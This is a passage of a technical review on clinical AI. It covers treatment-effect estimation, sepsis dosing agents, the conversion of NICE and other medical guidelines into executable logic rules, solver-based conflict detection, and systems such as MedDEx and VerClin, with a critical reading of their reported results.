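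τ(x) ≈ Σ (Tᵢ − e(xᵢ))(Yᵢ − m(xᵢ)) / Σ (Tᵢ − e(xᵢ))²

where e(xᵢ) is the predicted chance of treatment, m(xᵢ) is the predicted outcome, and the sums run over patients similar to x. If patients who received the treatment unexpectedly also did unexpectedly well, the estimated effect is positive. The method adjusts only for observed confounders, so it still requires exchangeability.

Agents can already choose and run such methods. *Causal MAS* (2025), a survey, describes Causal-Copilot, which reads a question about a dataset, prepares the data and selects an algorithm from a library. In *LLM-based Agents for Automated Confounder Discovery and Subgroup Analysis in Causal Inference* (2025), an agent suggests confounders that analysts may have overlooked, though its estimates were only about as good as those of standard machine learning.

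Another gap arises in conversations with patients, where the agent has only a short description of the patient but the estimator may have learned from complete hospital records. *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (2025) argues that a language model's own estimates are biased in this situation because the text leaves out confounders. In its proposed correction, the language model only generates text in an intermediate step, and a separate method produces the estimate.

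### Agents that consult a model before treating

The tools described so far serve analysts who study groups of patients. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents SepsisAgent, which consults a simulator before it recommends fluids and vasopressors for a patient with sepsis. The simulator was trained on 20,092 intensive care stays, divided into four-hour steps with 42 clinical variables. Given a patient's history and one of 25 combinations of doses, it predicts the next set of readings and the risk of a bad outcome. The agent proposes several combinations, compares the predicted responses and picks one. The difference between the predictions for two combinations amounts to an estimate of a treatment effect.

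Before training their own agent, Wu and colleagues gave the simulator to three existing language models and tested them on 725 patient episodes. They then added a short summary of the sepsis guidelines. Each cell in the table shows results for the model alone, with the simulator, and with both the simulator and the guideline summary.

| Model | Estimated value of treatment | Guideline adherence | Overdosing |
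|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.13 → 7.61 → 7.31 | 80.6% → 84.1% → 94.0% | 2.18% → 2.87% → 1.60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.17 → 4.05 → 4.49 | 96.4% → 93.6% → 95.2% | 2.58% → 2.60% → 1.16% |
| o3 | 8.32 → 8.78 → 9.46 | 90.6% → 92.1% → 96.9% | 1.57% → 1.72% → 0.24% |
| Clinicians | 5.06 | 94.8% | 0.19% |

The simulator alone raised the estimated value for two models and halved it for the third. Overdosing rose slightly for all three and fell only when the models also received the guideline summary. Wu and colleagues explain that a model may choose a dose because it brings a short-term improvement in the simulation, even though it harms the patient later. They therefore trained SepsisAgent to use the simulator, and report that it had a higher estimated value and a better safety record than the other systems they tested.

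There are reasons to doubt the estimated values, however. GPT-4.1-mini scored higher than the clinicians without any help, although it followed the guideline less often and overdosed patients about eleven times as often. The values in the table come from a doubly robust estimator, which combines a model of outcomes with extra weight for patients whose actual treatment resembled the proposed one. A second estimator showed Gemini's value rising from 9.09 to 10.01 with the simulator, while the first showed it halving. Because the two estimators disagree about whether the simulator helped, neither is a good basis for choosing a treatment.

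Because the simulator learned from hospital records, confounding by indication can also distort its predictions unless the 42 variables capture every factor that influenced both the doctors' treatment choices and the outcome. The simulator distinguished fairly well between patients who had a bad outcome and those who didn't, scoring 0.804 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But this score measures its predictions for the treatments patients received, not for the alternatives the agent is comparing.

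R-LLMC, the system in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, avoids one of these problems because its language model only proposes doses, and a separate numerical model uses the estimates to choose among them. A second language model writes the explanation afterwards, so a persuasive argument can't influence the choice. On patients held back from training, R-LLMC's doubly robust value was 0.214 higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). This result also rests only on historical records.

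*Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026) describes a model that generates possible courses of illness for patients admitted with COVID-19 as if a few of their characteristics were different. The paper leaves out alternative treatments because simulating them would need robust causal modelling, and because researchers have no widely accepted way to test whether such simulations are right.

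## How is a written guideline turned into rules a computer can run?

The guideline summary that reduced overdosing in Wu and colleagues' sepsis test was text in a prompt, so the models' answers could still violate it. A rule engine can enforce a guideline, but only after someone has rewritten its sentences as rules and put the patient's record into a form the rules can use. Clinicians and programmers have done this by hand since the early 1990s. Language models can now draft both the rules and the converted records, and two studies from 2026 measured how often the drafts are correct.

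### Arden Syntax and PROforma

Arden Syntax, one of the first languages for medical rules, divides knowledge into modules. According to HL7, which publishes the standard, each module holds enough logic for a single medical decision, and a program called an event monitor runs the modules automatically. For example, a module could run when a new kidney test result arrives and alert the doctor if the result is below a set threshold and the patient takes digoxin.

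PROforma can describe plans that unfold over time. A plan contains decisions, actions, requests for data and smaller plans, and each option in a decision comes with arguments that the system can show to the user. Sutton, Taylor and Earle (2006), in *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*, used PROforma to build a system for six pharmacies that monitored patients with high blood pressure. The system could refer a patient urgently, suggest a change of medication, or ask the patient to return in two, four or eight weeks.

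PROforma could express most of the medical logic, but using it was laborious. The team first had to resolve ambiguities in the guideline with clinicians. PROforma had no complete way to draw a rule on paper, so they drew the rules in another notation and then translated the drawings. It also couldn't state that only one of the actions may happen at a time, although the rest of the system relied on this.

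The designers of Arden Syntax wanted clinical experts to write and read the logic themselves, as Jenders, Adlassnig and colleagues recount, though programmers later asked for more complex features. After nearly two decades the language still had few users, according to *Executing medical logic modules expressed in ArdenML using Drools* (2011), which lists a complex syntax, the lack of a generally available compiler and difficulty connecting modules to local data among the likely reasons. *Retrospective checking of compliance with practice guidelines for acute stroke care* calls the difficulty with local data the "curly braces problem". Each module defines patient data in the local format, so another hospital has to rewrite those parts before it can use the module.

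Rules therefore tended to stay where they were written. *A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments* describes 2,300 medication rules in one health system that others could probably use, but only if somebody copied them by hand. HL7 (2023) released a trial-use edition of Arden Syntax that adds support for FHIR, a common format for exchanging health data. This helps with the data problem, but people still have to write the rules.

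### One sentence as a rule

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes clinical guidelines for England and Wales. Its guideline on pancreatic cancer tells doctors to "offer a pancreatic protocol CT scan to people with pancreatic abnormalities but no jaundice". The sentence has four parts:

- **Population:** adults under investigation for pancreatic cancer
- **Condition:** an earlier scan showed abnormalities of the pancreas
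- **Action:** offer the CT scan
- **Exception:** the patient has jaundice

*MedGuideX* (2026), which turns guidelines into training material for models, extracts these same parts along with the grade of evidence.

As a rule, the sentence becomes:

`offer("pancreatic protocol CT") :- have("pancreatic abnormalities"), not have("jaundice").`

The symbol `:-` means "if", and the comma means "and". The program also needs facts about the patient. If the only fact is `have("pancreatic abnormalities")`, the rule applies and the program offers the scan. If someone adds `have("jaundice")`, the rule no longer applies. The patient may still get the scan under a separate recommendation for people with obstructive jaundice.

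The rule omits the patient population, which appears in the guideline's title but not in the sentence, so the rule would also apply to a child. This does no harm if the program only receives adults with suspected pancreatic cancer, but it could matter a great deal if a medical agent combines the rule with hundreds of others.

### Converting the NICE guidelines

The rule above comes from Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, who had Claude Opus 4.5 translate guidance on pancreatic and lung cancer. They used answer set programming, a way of writing programs as logical rules and letting a solver work out what follows. The translation takes three steps:

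1. The model lists the constants, which are the things the guideline mentions, such as "jaundice" or "CT", and sorts them into categories.
2. It defines the predicates, which are relations that can hold for a constant. `have(S)` means that the patient has symptom S, and `offer(I)` means that the doctor should offer scan I.
3. It combines constants and predicates into rules.

The prompt for each step contains six worked examples. People can inspect and correct the output of each step before the next one begins.

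Rules can take more complicated forms than the CT example. One recommendation concerns an urgent CT scan for people aged 60 and over who have weight loss and any of seven other findings, such as back pain or new diabetes. The corresponding rule requires between one and seven items from that list. A ban becomes a rule with nothing before the `:-`. NICE advises against using endoscopic ultrasound (EUS) to look for pancreatic cancer in people with hereditary pancreatitis, which in simplified form gives:

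`:- have("hereditary pancreatitis"), offer("EUS").`

This is a hard constraint, because the solver rejects any result in which both statements are true. If another rule leaves EUS as the only option for such a patient, no result is acceptable and the solver returns no recommendations at all. That is safer than violating the constraint without warning, but someone has to notice that the recommendations are missing and deal with the problem.

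In a separate step, the language model receives the finished rules and a short description of a patient, called a vignette, and writes down the facts that the rules could use. For a 63-year-old man with abdominal pain and an abnormal pancreas on CT, these might include `age(63)` and `have("pancreatic abnormalities")`. The solver, a program called Clingo, then applies the rules to these facts to work out the recommendations. Each recommendation can be traced to the rules and facts that produced it.

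The solver matches names exactly. In the team's worked example, the list of constants contains "unclear diagnosis", but the rule contains "diagnosis unclear", so a patient fact in the first form would never trigger the rule. The model is given the rules when it writes the facts, which should prevent most such mismatches.

Missing facts are a bigger danger, because Clingo treats anything it can't find or derive as false. A patient nobody examined for jaundice counts as not having it. Gupta and colleagues warn that a practical system must distinguish between findings that are absent, unknown, and ruled out by a clinician. One solution is to require a recorded statement that the patient has no jaundice, and to have the agent ask if there isn't one.

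### How accurate was the conversion?

The model produced 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer. Three clinicians compared each rule with the original text, aided by a plain English version. On average, they judged only 54.8% of the lung cancer rules completely correct. They rated the pancreatic cancer rules higher, but lung cancer is the fairer test because all six worked examples in the prompt came from the pancreatic cancer guideline, which gave the model some of the answers. One of those examples is the urgent CT rule, which the paper prints as a sample of the model's output.

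Working in three steps didn't make the lung cancer rules more accurate. When the model wrote the rules in a single step with the same examples, the clinicians judged 58.2% of them correct, and chance could easily explain the difference from the three-step result. The three-step method left fewer recommendations untranslated, which helps because a reviewer can correct a faulty rule more easily than they can notice a missing one.

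Most errors were omissions. A rule might recommend surveillance without naming the disease to look for, or drop the word "urgent". The model also repeatedly failed to capture the order of events. The guideline says to offer the CT scan before draining a blocked bile duct, but the model did not represent the drainage as a separate procedure, so the rule omitted the order. The model rarely invented content. In the single pancreatic case, it wrote "pancreatic protocol CT" where the guideline only said "CT".

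Gupta and colleagues then ran the pancreatic rules on 20 vignettes written by oncologists. Across the 20 patients, the system produced 59 of the 77 expected recommendations and added seven that didn't belong, for a precision of 0.894, a recall of 0.766 and an F1 of 0.825. It got the complete set right for six patients. Excluding the one rule that applied to every patient, it found 39 of 57 expected recommendations, or 68%.

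The team attributes most of these errors to missing or superfluous patient facts rather than to the rules. If so, a perfect translation of the guideline would still have left many of the recommendations wrong. The vignettes also triggered only about 64% of the rules, so the rest could contain errors that this test could not detect. Gupta and colleagues say that the system isn't ready for clinical use and that experts will still need to review the rules. These results don't show whether a rule engine does better than a model that reads the guideline directly, but *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) compares the two.

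### 565 rules checked one by one

In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, Xie and Du (2026) report a larger audit. They used 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a group of diabetes drugs that doctors also prescribe for heart and kidney disease. The language model DeepSeek-V3.1 matched the medical terms to standard codes, turned them into conditions that a program can test, and assembled the rules. One of the two researchers, who has training in both medicine and data science, then checked 565 rules. A rule passed only if its conditions, drug and action all matched the meaning of the text exactly.

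By this standard, 80.1% were right. The errors were of four kinds:

| Kind of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lost context | 63 | A recommendation in the section on type 2 diabetes becomes a rule that doesn't require the patient to have diabetes |
| Wrong drug or term | 23 | The rule names a different SGLT2 inhibitor from the one in the text |
| Distorted condition | 14 | "Below" a threshold becomes "above" it |
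| Wrong strength of action | 9 | "Should be considered" becomes "recommend" |

These add up to 109, although Xie and Du give a total of 111. The most common error is the one in the CT example, where the rule left out the population because it was given in the title.

The 80.1% can't be compared directly with the 54.8% for lung cancer, because the studies used different models, guidelines and scoring. The audit also covers only drug recommendations that name both a population and an action, which are the easiest kind to translate. Only one person did the checking, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have disagreed.

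Xie and Du point out that a solver's conclusions are correct only relative to the rules it receives. If a rule is mistakenly written with "above 30" instead of "below 30", the program will apply it to the wrong patients every time. A language model that misreads a guideline may still get the next patient right, but a faulty rule affects every patient it covers. However, correcting the rule once fixes the error for all of them.

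Errors also spread when one rule depends on another. In the pancreatic guideline, a second rule offers further tests if the CT scan leaves the diagnosis unclear. If an error in the first rule prevents the scan from being offered, the second rule can't apply. If each rule independently had an 80% chance of being right, a recommendation that depends on three rules in a row would have about a 51% chance (0.8³) of relying only on correct rules.

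### When two rules can't both be followed

Most guidelines cover a single disease, but many patients have several. Xie and Du used Z3, a satisfiability solver, to look for contradictions between guidelines. Such a program takes a set of logical conditions and either finds values that make all of them true at once or proves that there are none.

Consider two of their rules. The first recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor for patients with type 2 diabetes and kidney disease whose eGFR, another measure of kidney function, is between 30 and 45. The second says that patients whose low blood pressure causes symptoms must not take the drug. The solver first checks whether one patient could meet both conditions:

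diabetes ∧ kidney disease ∧ 30 ≤ eGFR ≤ 45 ∧ symptomatic low blood pressure

The symbol ∧ means "and". A patient with an eGFR of 40 and all three diagnoses satisfies the formula, so both rules can apply to the same person. The system then compares the actions and finds a conflict, because the first rule allows the drug and the second prohibits it. If the second rule required an eGFR above 60, no value could satisfy both conditions, so the rules would not conflict.

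The solver can also determine how two groups of patients relate. To check whether everyone with an eGFR below 30 also has one below 45, it searches for a value that is below 30 but not below 45. No such value exists, so the first group lies entirely within the second. Xie and Du use such tests to sort conflicts into three kinds. They corrected the translation errors by hand before running the tests on the full set of rules.

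| Kind of conflict | Relation between the groups | Example | Pairs of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Identical | eGFR below 15 or dialysis: one rule continues the SGLT2 inhibitor, the other stops it | 37 |
| Implication | One lies within the other | eGFR below 30: metformin contraindicated; eGFR below 45: avoid metformin | 115 |
| Local | They overlap | The kidney disease and low blood pressure rules above | 2,442 |

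Xie and Du report that 90.6% of the conflicts are local, though these counts give 94.1%. Both figures overstate how contradictory the guidelines are. One contraindication conflicts with every rule that recommends the drug on other grounds, so 50 recommendations and 50 contraindications for the same drug could produce 2,500 conflicting pairs. Doctors also read most recommendations as applying "unless contraindicated", which resolves many of these conflicts. In the metformin example, both rules advise against the drug and differ only in how strongly. The 37 intrinsic conflicts are the most serious, because the guidelines give opposite instructions for the same patients.

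### Can language models find the conflicts themselves?

Xie and Du assembled 226 pairs of rules for a comparison with language models. Clinical experts checked the pairs, which comprised 97 conflicts, 69 redundancies (two rules that give the same advice to overlapping groups) and 60 pairs with no relation. The pipeline in the table ran without human corrections.

| System | Conflict precision | Conflict recall | Conflict F1 | Redundancy F1 |
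|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation plus solver | 0.826 | 0.898 | 0.861 | 0.729 |
| GPT-5 | 0.750 | 0.186 | 0.298 | 0.500 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.500 | 0.144 | 0.224 | 0.587 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.750 | 0.093 | 0.165 | 0.558 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.727 | 0.082 | 0.148 | 0.616 |

GPT-5 found about 18 of the 97 conflicts, and DeepSeek-V3.1 found 8% of them by itself. The pipeline uses DeepSeek-V3.1 to translate the rules and found 90%, so the improvement over that model comes from the formal rules and the solver.

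However, the test favours the pipeline. The pairs came from the pipeline's own output, so a conflict that it missed completely is unlikely to be in the set, even though experts corrected the labels. The labels also follow Xie and Du's own definitions, so a model that saw no conflict between "avoid metformin" and "metformin contraindicated" would lose marks for a reasonable answer. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so newer models may do better.

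### Conflicts that no guideline mentions

A solver can only compare what the rules state, and guidelines leave out many dangerous combinations. *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions* (Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues, 2015) checked each drug recommended in 12 NICE guidelines against the *British National Formulary*, the UK's standard prescribing reference. Drugs in the type 2 diabetes guideline had 133 potentially serious interactions with other drugs in the 12 guidelines, but that guideline mentioned only two of them. The heart failure guideline mentioned none of the 111 interactions involving its drugs.

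These drugs also had 32 potentially serious interactions with the other diseases, 27 of them with chronic kidney disease. The diabetes guideline mentioned only one of the 32.

If one guideline says to offer drug A and another says to offer drug B, a solver finds no contradiction, because a doctor can prescribe both. If the combination is dangerous, the solver detects this only if someone adds a rule forbidding it, such as `:- offer("A"), offer("B").`, from a source like the *Formulary*.

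Even treatments that don't interact can together be too much for a patient. *Adoption of Clinical Decision Support in Multimorbidity*, a systematic review, describes how Boyd and colleagues applied the guidelines to a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with five chronic diseases. She would have had to take 12 medications in 19 doses a day and follow 14 other treatments, such as diets and self-monitoring. A solver could accept this plan because no rule limits the total.

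### Who decides between conflicting rules?

After the solver finds that the kidney disease and low blood pressure rules conflict, the doctor still doesn't know whether to prescribe the drug. The first rule protects the kidneys over years, while the second avoids an immediate danger. Xie and Du's system flags the patient and leaves the choice to a clinician. They suggest such systems need a ranking of clinical priorities but don't provide one.

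Any automatic ranking of conflicting rules would itself be a medical judgement. Preferring the newer guideline makes sense when the conflict comes from an outdated eGFR threshold, but for the patient with low blood pressure, it would make the treatment depend on which committee published last. Preferring the more specific rule doesn't help, because neither rule's patients are a subset of the other's. Following every contraindication is the cautious choice, and probably the right default for an agent, but it could permanently deny the patient a useful drug when a doctor might have treated the low blood pressure first and started the drug later.

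Scott, Heigl and colleagues report in *Modelling clinical narrative as computable knowledge*, which describes a NICE project, that clinicians have no agreed method for choosing between guidelines. They say hospital doctors in the UK tend to follow local guidelines first, then NICE's, then international ones. In 2019, the European Society of Cardiology recommended routine SGLT2 inhibitors for patients at high cardiovascular risk, but NICE did so only from 2022. Between those dates, faithful translations of the two guidelines would have given the same patient different advice.

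### What resists translation

NICE uses "offer" for strong recommendations and "consider" for weaker ones. Gupta and colleagues keep the distinction by writing `consider("CT", "urgent")`. The program can then work out which patients the recommendation covers, but not which of them should have the scan. If an agent treats "consider" as an order, some patients will have scans that the guideline left to the doctor's judgement. If it ignores the recommendation, some doctors won't be reminded to consider a scan.

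Other terms need a definition before a program can use them. In the NICE project, clinicians and software developers sorted the terms in the type 2 diabetes guideline into three groups. A program could handle "stable" and "unstable" diabetes, because known blood sugar values define them. Clinicians had to help with abnormal types of haemoglobin, which can make the HbA1c test misleading. Clinicians alone had to handle an instruction to investigate "unexplained discrepancies" between HbA1c and other glucose measurements, because the guideline doesn't define what counts as an explanation.

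Some of the missing information doesn't exist until the doctor and patient have talked. For example, the guideline tells doctors to agree on an individual HbA1c target with each patient. A rule can compare a test result with that target, but the record may contain the target only as free text. Sutton and colleagues deliberately left some decisions out of their system. If a patient needed a second blood pressure drug, the family doctor chose it, partly because the team thought this would make doctors trust the system more.

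Guidelines also leave gaps that a human reader fills without noticing. The NICE project's draft rule for metformin is to prescribe it "unless contraindicated", with a note that another rule can define the contraindications. Until someone writes that rule, a computer can't apply the exception. Rules written by experts also need checking. The same NICE draft gives an HbA1c threshold in millimoles per litre, which is a unit for blood glucose, not HbA1c. Gupta and colleagues made a similar mistake in their prompt, whose worked example for "aged 60 and over" requires an age above 60. The model's own rule included 60-year-olds, as the guideline does.

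Some sentences in a guideline can't be turned into rules about individual patients. For example, NICE recommends that every cancer alliance, a regional group of cancer services, should have a system of rapid access to a certain kind of scan. No fact about a patient could trigger this recommendation. *MedGuideX* discards any recommendation that doesn't describe a concrete action or that doesn't fit the form "if this condition, then this action". This is reasonable, but people can mistake the remaining rules for the whole guideline.

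A rule engine returns the same empty result whether the guideline lists a treatment as safe, never mentions it, or discusses it in a sentence that was left out of the translation. An agent can mistake that empty result for approval. For example, the tramadol rule in MedPIC-Bench gives no instruction for a clearance of 52, so an agent could wrongly conclude that the guideline approves the drug at that level. To tell these cases apart, developers would have to keep a list of the untranslated sentences and have the agent show the relevant ones to the clinician.

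## Should the model or a rule engine make the guideline decision?

Even if a guideline has been translated into correct rules, they still have to be applied to the patient. A language model can read the guideline and choose the recommendation itself. Or the model can read the patient's record, a rule engine can choose the recommendation, and the model can then write the answer. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* compares the two approaches and presents MedDEx, a system in which the rule engine chooses.

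### How MedDEx divides the work

MedDEx handles a case in three steps:

1. The language model reads the record and fills in the conditions that the guideline uses, each from a fixed list of values. Where a condition needs a calculation, the model only copies out the evidence, such as the size of a tumour.
2. The rule engine calculates the derived facts, adds them to the patient state, and follows the guideline's decision graph to an end point. It returns the options that the guideline permits there.
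3. The model writes the answer, using the record, the patient state and the guideline text for the permitted options.

The patient state is s = ŝ ∪ F(e), where ŝ is the values the model read, e is the evidence it copied and F is the calculation rules. The rule engine R then computes the permitted options, O = R(s), without a language model. But the model still determines what the engine receives about the patient. It also controls the final answer, and the paper describes no program that would reject an answer outside O.

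One of the paper's cases concerns lung cancer. Doctors describe the spread of this disease with three categories: T for the size and local growth of the tumour, N for cancer in nearby lymph nodes, and M for distant metastases. The record describes a 1.8-centimetre tumour that surgeons have removed, cancer in one of two lymph nodes at the root of the lung, and an EGFR gene mutation. The model extracts these facts, and the engine's stage calculator returns T1b (between 1 and 2 centimetres), N1 and M0.

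The engine then tests nine treatment scenarios in a fixed order. It skips the first five because they require distant metastases. The sixth requires surgery intended to cure and no metastases, which fits this patient, so the model receives the guideline text on treatment after surgery. The model recommends at least three years of osimertinib, a drug that targets the EGFR mutation, as the treating clinician had done. MedAgents, a system in which several language-model "specialists" discuss the case, never chose a scenario and suggested chemotherapy or any drug of osimertinib's type.

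### Following a decision tree

The MedDEx team used small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and gave every method the same guideline knowledge. Two of their three benchmarks use cases built around decision trees. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Method | MEGA-CDP, agreement with the guideline's conclusion | MedGUIDE, correct answers | Model calls per MedGUIDE case |
|---|---|---|---|
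| One model call | 83.17% | 68.77% | 1.0 |
| MA-RAG (repeated retrieval) | 83.71% | 69.27% | 1.1 |
| MedAgents | 77.15% | 69.36% | 20.7 |
| MedDEx | 96.29% | 69.70% | 2.0 |

The large gain on MEGA-CDP depends partly on how the benchmark was built. In *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 turn each guideline into a tree of yes-or-no questions. They listed every path from the top of a tree to a conclusion and had GPT-5.2 write a patient case for each path. They told it to include the facts on the path and nothing else, so these cases are much easier to read than a hospital record.

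MedDEx's rules also come from the same trees as the correct answers. If GPT-5.2 mistranslated a guideline, the case, the answer and the rule would all contain the error, and MedDEx would get full marks for following it. The benchmark's quality check found problems in fewer than 0.5% of the paths from 500 sampled guidelines, but part of that check relied on a language model. The result is good evidence that a rule engine follows a given tree more reliably than a small model does, but not that the tree matches the guideline. An LLM judge rated each conclusion from 1 to 5 and the team converted the ratings to a scale of 0 to 100, so the 96.29% is not the share of cases that were correct.

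MedGUIDE has 7,747 multiple-choice questions based on 53 decision trees, so MedDEx's lead of 0.34 points over MedAgents amounts to about 26 questions. MedDEx takes 1.1 seconds per case, compared with 152.3 for MedAgents, but a single model call is even faster and scores less than a point lower. The paper attributes the small gain to questions where the engine leaves several options permitted and the model still has to choose among them.

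### Real lung cancer records

The third benchmark, *LungCURE* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), is the hardest of the three to read. It contains 1,000 cases from more than ten Chinese hospitals, with imaging and pathology reports, clinical notes and genetic tests. The reference answers are clinicians' staging and treatment plans. The team also built LCAgent, which uses rules to combine the three staging categories and select the guideline text. Each cell below gives Qwen3-8B's result in Chinese and then in English.

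| Method | Exact stage | Plan agreement, stage supplied | Plan agreement, record only | Drug precision, record only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model call | 2.3% / 3.4% | 54.5 / 51.7 | 53.4 / 49.6 | 47.5% / 53.4% |
| LCAgent | 22.1% / 18.3% | 65.6 / 58.4 | 57.4 / 49.2 | 45.1% / 57.1% |
| MedDEx | 30.3% / 31.9% | 60.9 / 62.5 | 53.9 / 55.8 | 63.5% / 65.2% |

MedDEx got all three staging categories right in only about 30% of cases. LCAgent's Chinese plans agreed better with the clinicians' than MedDEx's did, with or without the correct stage. Without the correct stage, MedDEx's Chinese plans scored only half a point higher than those from a single model call. MedDEx has a much clearer advantage in drug precision, the share of recommended drugs that match the clinician's plan. The team also ran an English test with Qwen2.5-7B in which an ordinary program, instead of an LLM judge, compared the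 drug names. MedDEx still came first, but its precision from the record alone was only 65.2%.

Many staging errors don't affect treatment. When the team removed the stage calculator from the Qwen2.5-7B version, exact staging in English fell from 26.9% to 8.1%, but plan agreement fell by only 1.3 points. The treatment scenarios depend on broader facts than the exact stage, such as whether there are distant metastases. If the model reads a tumour as 2.2 centimetres instead of 1.8, the stage changes from T1b to T1c, but the patient stays in the same scenario.

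### How much error comes from reading the record?

The stage calculator applies the same rules every time, so its mistakes must come mainly from the evidence it receives, unless the code or the reference stage is wrong. With Qwen2.5-7B in English, the calculator got T right in 52.5% of cases, N in 70.8% and M in 67.4%, compared with 27.1%, 36.5% and 44.2% for the model alone. The rules helped a great deal, but the model still misread or missed evidence in a large share of the records.

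Another experiment kept the scenario rules fixed and gave them progressively poorer input. A program had inferred each patient's reference scenario from keywords in the clinician's plan.

| Input to the scenario rules | Same scenario as the clinician's plan |
|---|---|
| Structured patient state and calculated stage | 67.0% |
| Without the stage calculator | 65.3% |
| Also without the separate staging step | 54.5% |
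| Free-text patient profile and the model's own stage | 24.7% |

The same rules can therefore do well or badly depending on how the model records the patient. In a separate test, agreement rose to 79.9% when the rules received the reference stage instead of a calculated one. If the two tests used the same model and cases, staging errors account for about 13 of the 33 points that MedDEx lost. The other 20 would include misread facts such as earlier treatment, patients whose clinicians departed from the guideline, and plans that the keyword program misclassified, so nobody can put an exact figure on the reading errors.

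That separate test is also the fairest comparison of the language model and the rule engine at choosing the scenario, because both received the same patient state and reference stage. With only a list of the scenarios, the model agreed with the clinician's plan in 38.3% of cases. Adding the guideline's entry rules word for word raised this to 59.5%. Asking the model to reason step by step left it about the same, at 58.3%, and nine worked examples lowered it to 35.4%. The rule engine agreed with the clinician's plan in 79.9% of cases.

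Most of that difference came from patients with distant metastases. The model's best result for them was 52.1%, against 86.8% for the engine. For other patients, the model with the entry rules was about four points behind the engine (69.2% against 73.5%). With step-by-step reasoning, the model chose the right broad group of scenarios as often as the engine did (94.2% for both), so its errors came mostly from confusing similar scenarios. The metastatic scenarios differ in details such as whether the cancer has a treatable mutation and whether it has grown despite earlier treatment.

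The choice of scenario had a smaller effect on the final plans. With the correct stage supplied, plan agreement was 65.5 when the engine chose the scenario and 60.8 when the model did. Agreement dropped to 49.8 when neither chose and the model received the text for all nine scenarios. Most of the benefit came from giving the model only the relevant part of the guideline, which even a small model could select fairly well by itself.

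The engine's handling of missing information is a more serious weakness. MedDEx allows "unknown" for a few facts, including mutation status and the patient's general fitness, but the tested version filled in other missing values with defaults. The stage calculator counts only metastases that the record confirms. If the model misses one, the calculator returns M0, and the engine may place the patient in its last scenario, which is for tumours that surgeons can remove. That scenario includes every M0 patient who didn't match an earlier rule, so a reading error can lead the engine to classify an advanced cancer as an early one.

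### When the record doesn't mention pregnancy

Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints*, present VerClin, a system that keeps missing information separate from negative findings. Each piece of guidance has triggers, which are conditions that make it relevant, and may have exclusions, which rule it out. A language model turns the patient's case into a list of claims with supporting evidence. A program then gives each condition one of four values:

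- **Entailed:** the evidence supports it.
- **Contradicted:** the evidence supports the opposite.
- **Both:** there is evidence each way.
- **Unknown:** the evidence doesn't settle it.

"Not" swaps entailed and contradicted and leaves "both" and unknown unchanged. "A and B" is contradicted if either part is contradicted. Otherwise, it is "both" if either part is "both", entailed if the two parts are entailed, and unknown in all other cases. "A or B" follows the same rules with entailed and contradicted swapped, so one entailed part makes it entailed.

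Suppose a guideline recommends an ACE inhibitor for patients with high blood pressure and diabetic kidney disease, but excludes pregnant patients because these drugs can harm a fetus. A 34-year-old woman's record confirms both diseases, so she meets the condition that triggers the recommendation. Whether the guideline recommends the drug for her then depends on what her record contains about pregnancy.

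| Evidence about pregnancy | Value of the exclusion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Positive test this week | Entailed | Guidance excluded |
| Negative test this week | Contradicted | Guidance matched |
| One note describes her as pregnant, another as not pregnant | Both | Unresolved |
| Nothing | Unknown | Guidance matched |

In the last row, the ACE inhibitor guidance goes forward although nobody has established whether the patient is pregnant, because in VerClin an unknown exclusion does not cancel a proved trigger. The outcome is the same as in Gupta and colleagues' conversion of the NICE guidelines, where the solver treated missing facts as false. Conflicting notes about pregnancy would hold the guidance back, but a record that doesn't mention pregnancy would not.

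VerClin has two further steps that might catch the problem. If an unknown value could still change the result, a language model looks for indirect evidence in the case. For example, a note that the baby is moving well would show that the patient is pregnant, even without the word "pregnant". If the model finds no such evidence, the value should stay unknown. Other language models then act as medical specialists and judge whether the guidance suits the patient. But VerClin keeps the guidance if any one of them accepts it, so a kidney reviewer's approval would override an obstetric reviewer's objection.

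The rule for unknown exclusions makes more sense for the kind of guidance Fan and colleagues have in mind. Their example is a 52-year-old man with chest tightness, a sore calf and a recent 13-hour flight. His first heart test is normal, but he could still have a clot in his lungs. When the guidance is to investigate urgently, it is more cautious to go ahead despite missing information, whereas a drug that could harm a fetus should wait. A record also rarely mentions every exclusion, so a system that stopped at every unknown would hold back most guidance. Developers could therefore require a recorded negative finding, like the one suggested for jaundice, only for dangerous exclusions such as pregnancy.

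VerClin also puts risky possibilities first when it passes accepted guidance to the model that writes the answer:

position = 1 + priority rank + trigger rank

The priority rank runs from 0 for critical to 3 for low, and the trigger rank from 0 for strong to 2 for weak. Critical guidance with a weak trigger gets position 3, ahead of low-priority guidance with a strong trigger at position 4. The order reflects how serious it would be to overlook something, not how probable a diagnosis is.

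### VerClin's results

Fan and colleagues compared VerClin with GPT-5.2 alone and with a version of GPT-5.2 that retrieved five pieces of guidance from the same collection.

| System | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional | LLMEval-Med (reasoning and safety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with high reasoning | 40.35 | 46.92 | 85.31 |
| GPT-5.2 with retrieval | 45.71 | 69.89 | 90.52 |
| VerClin | 50.44 | 74.38 | 90.52 |

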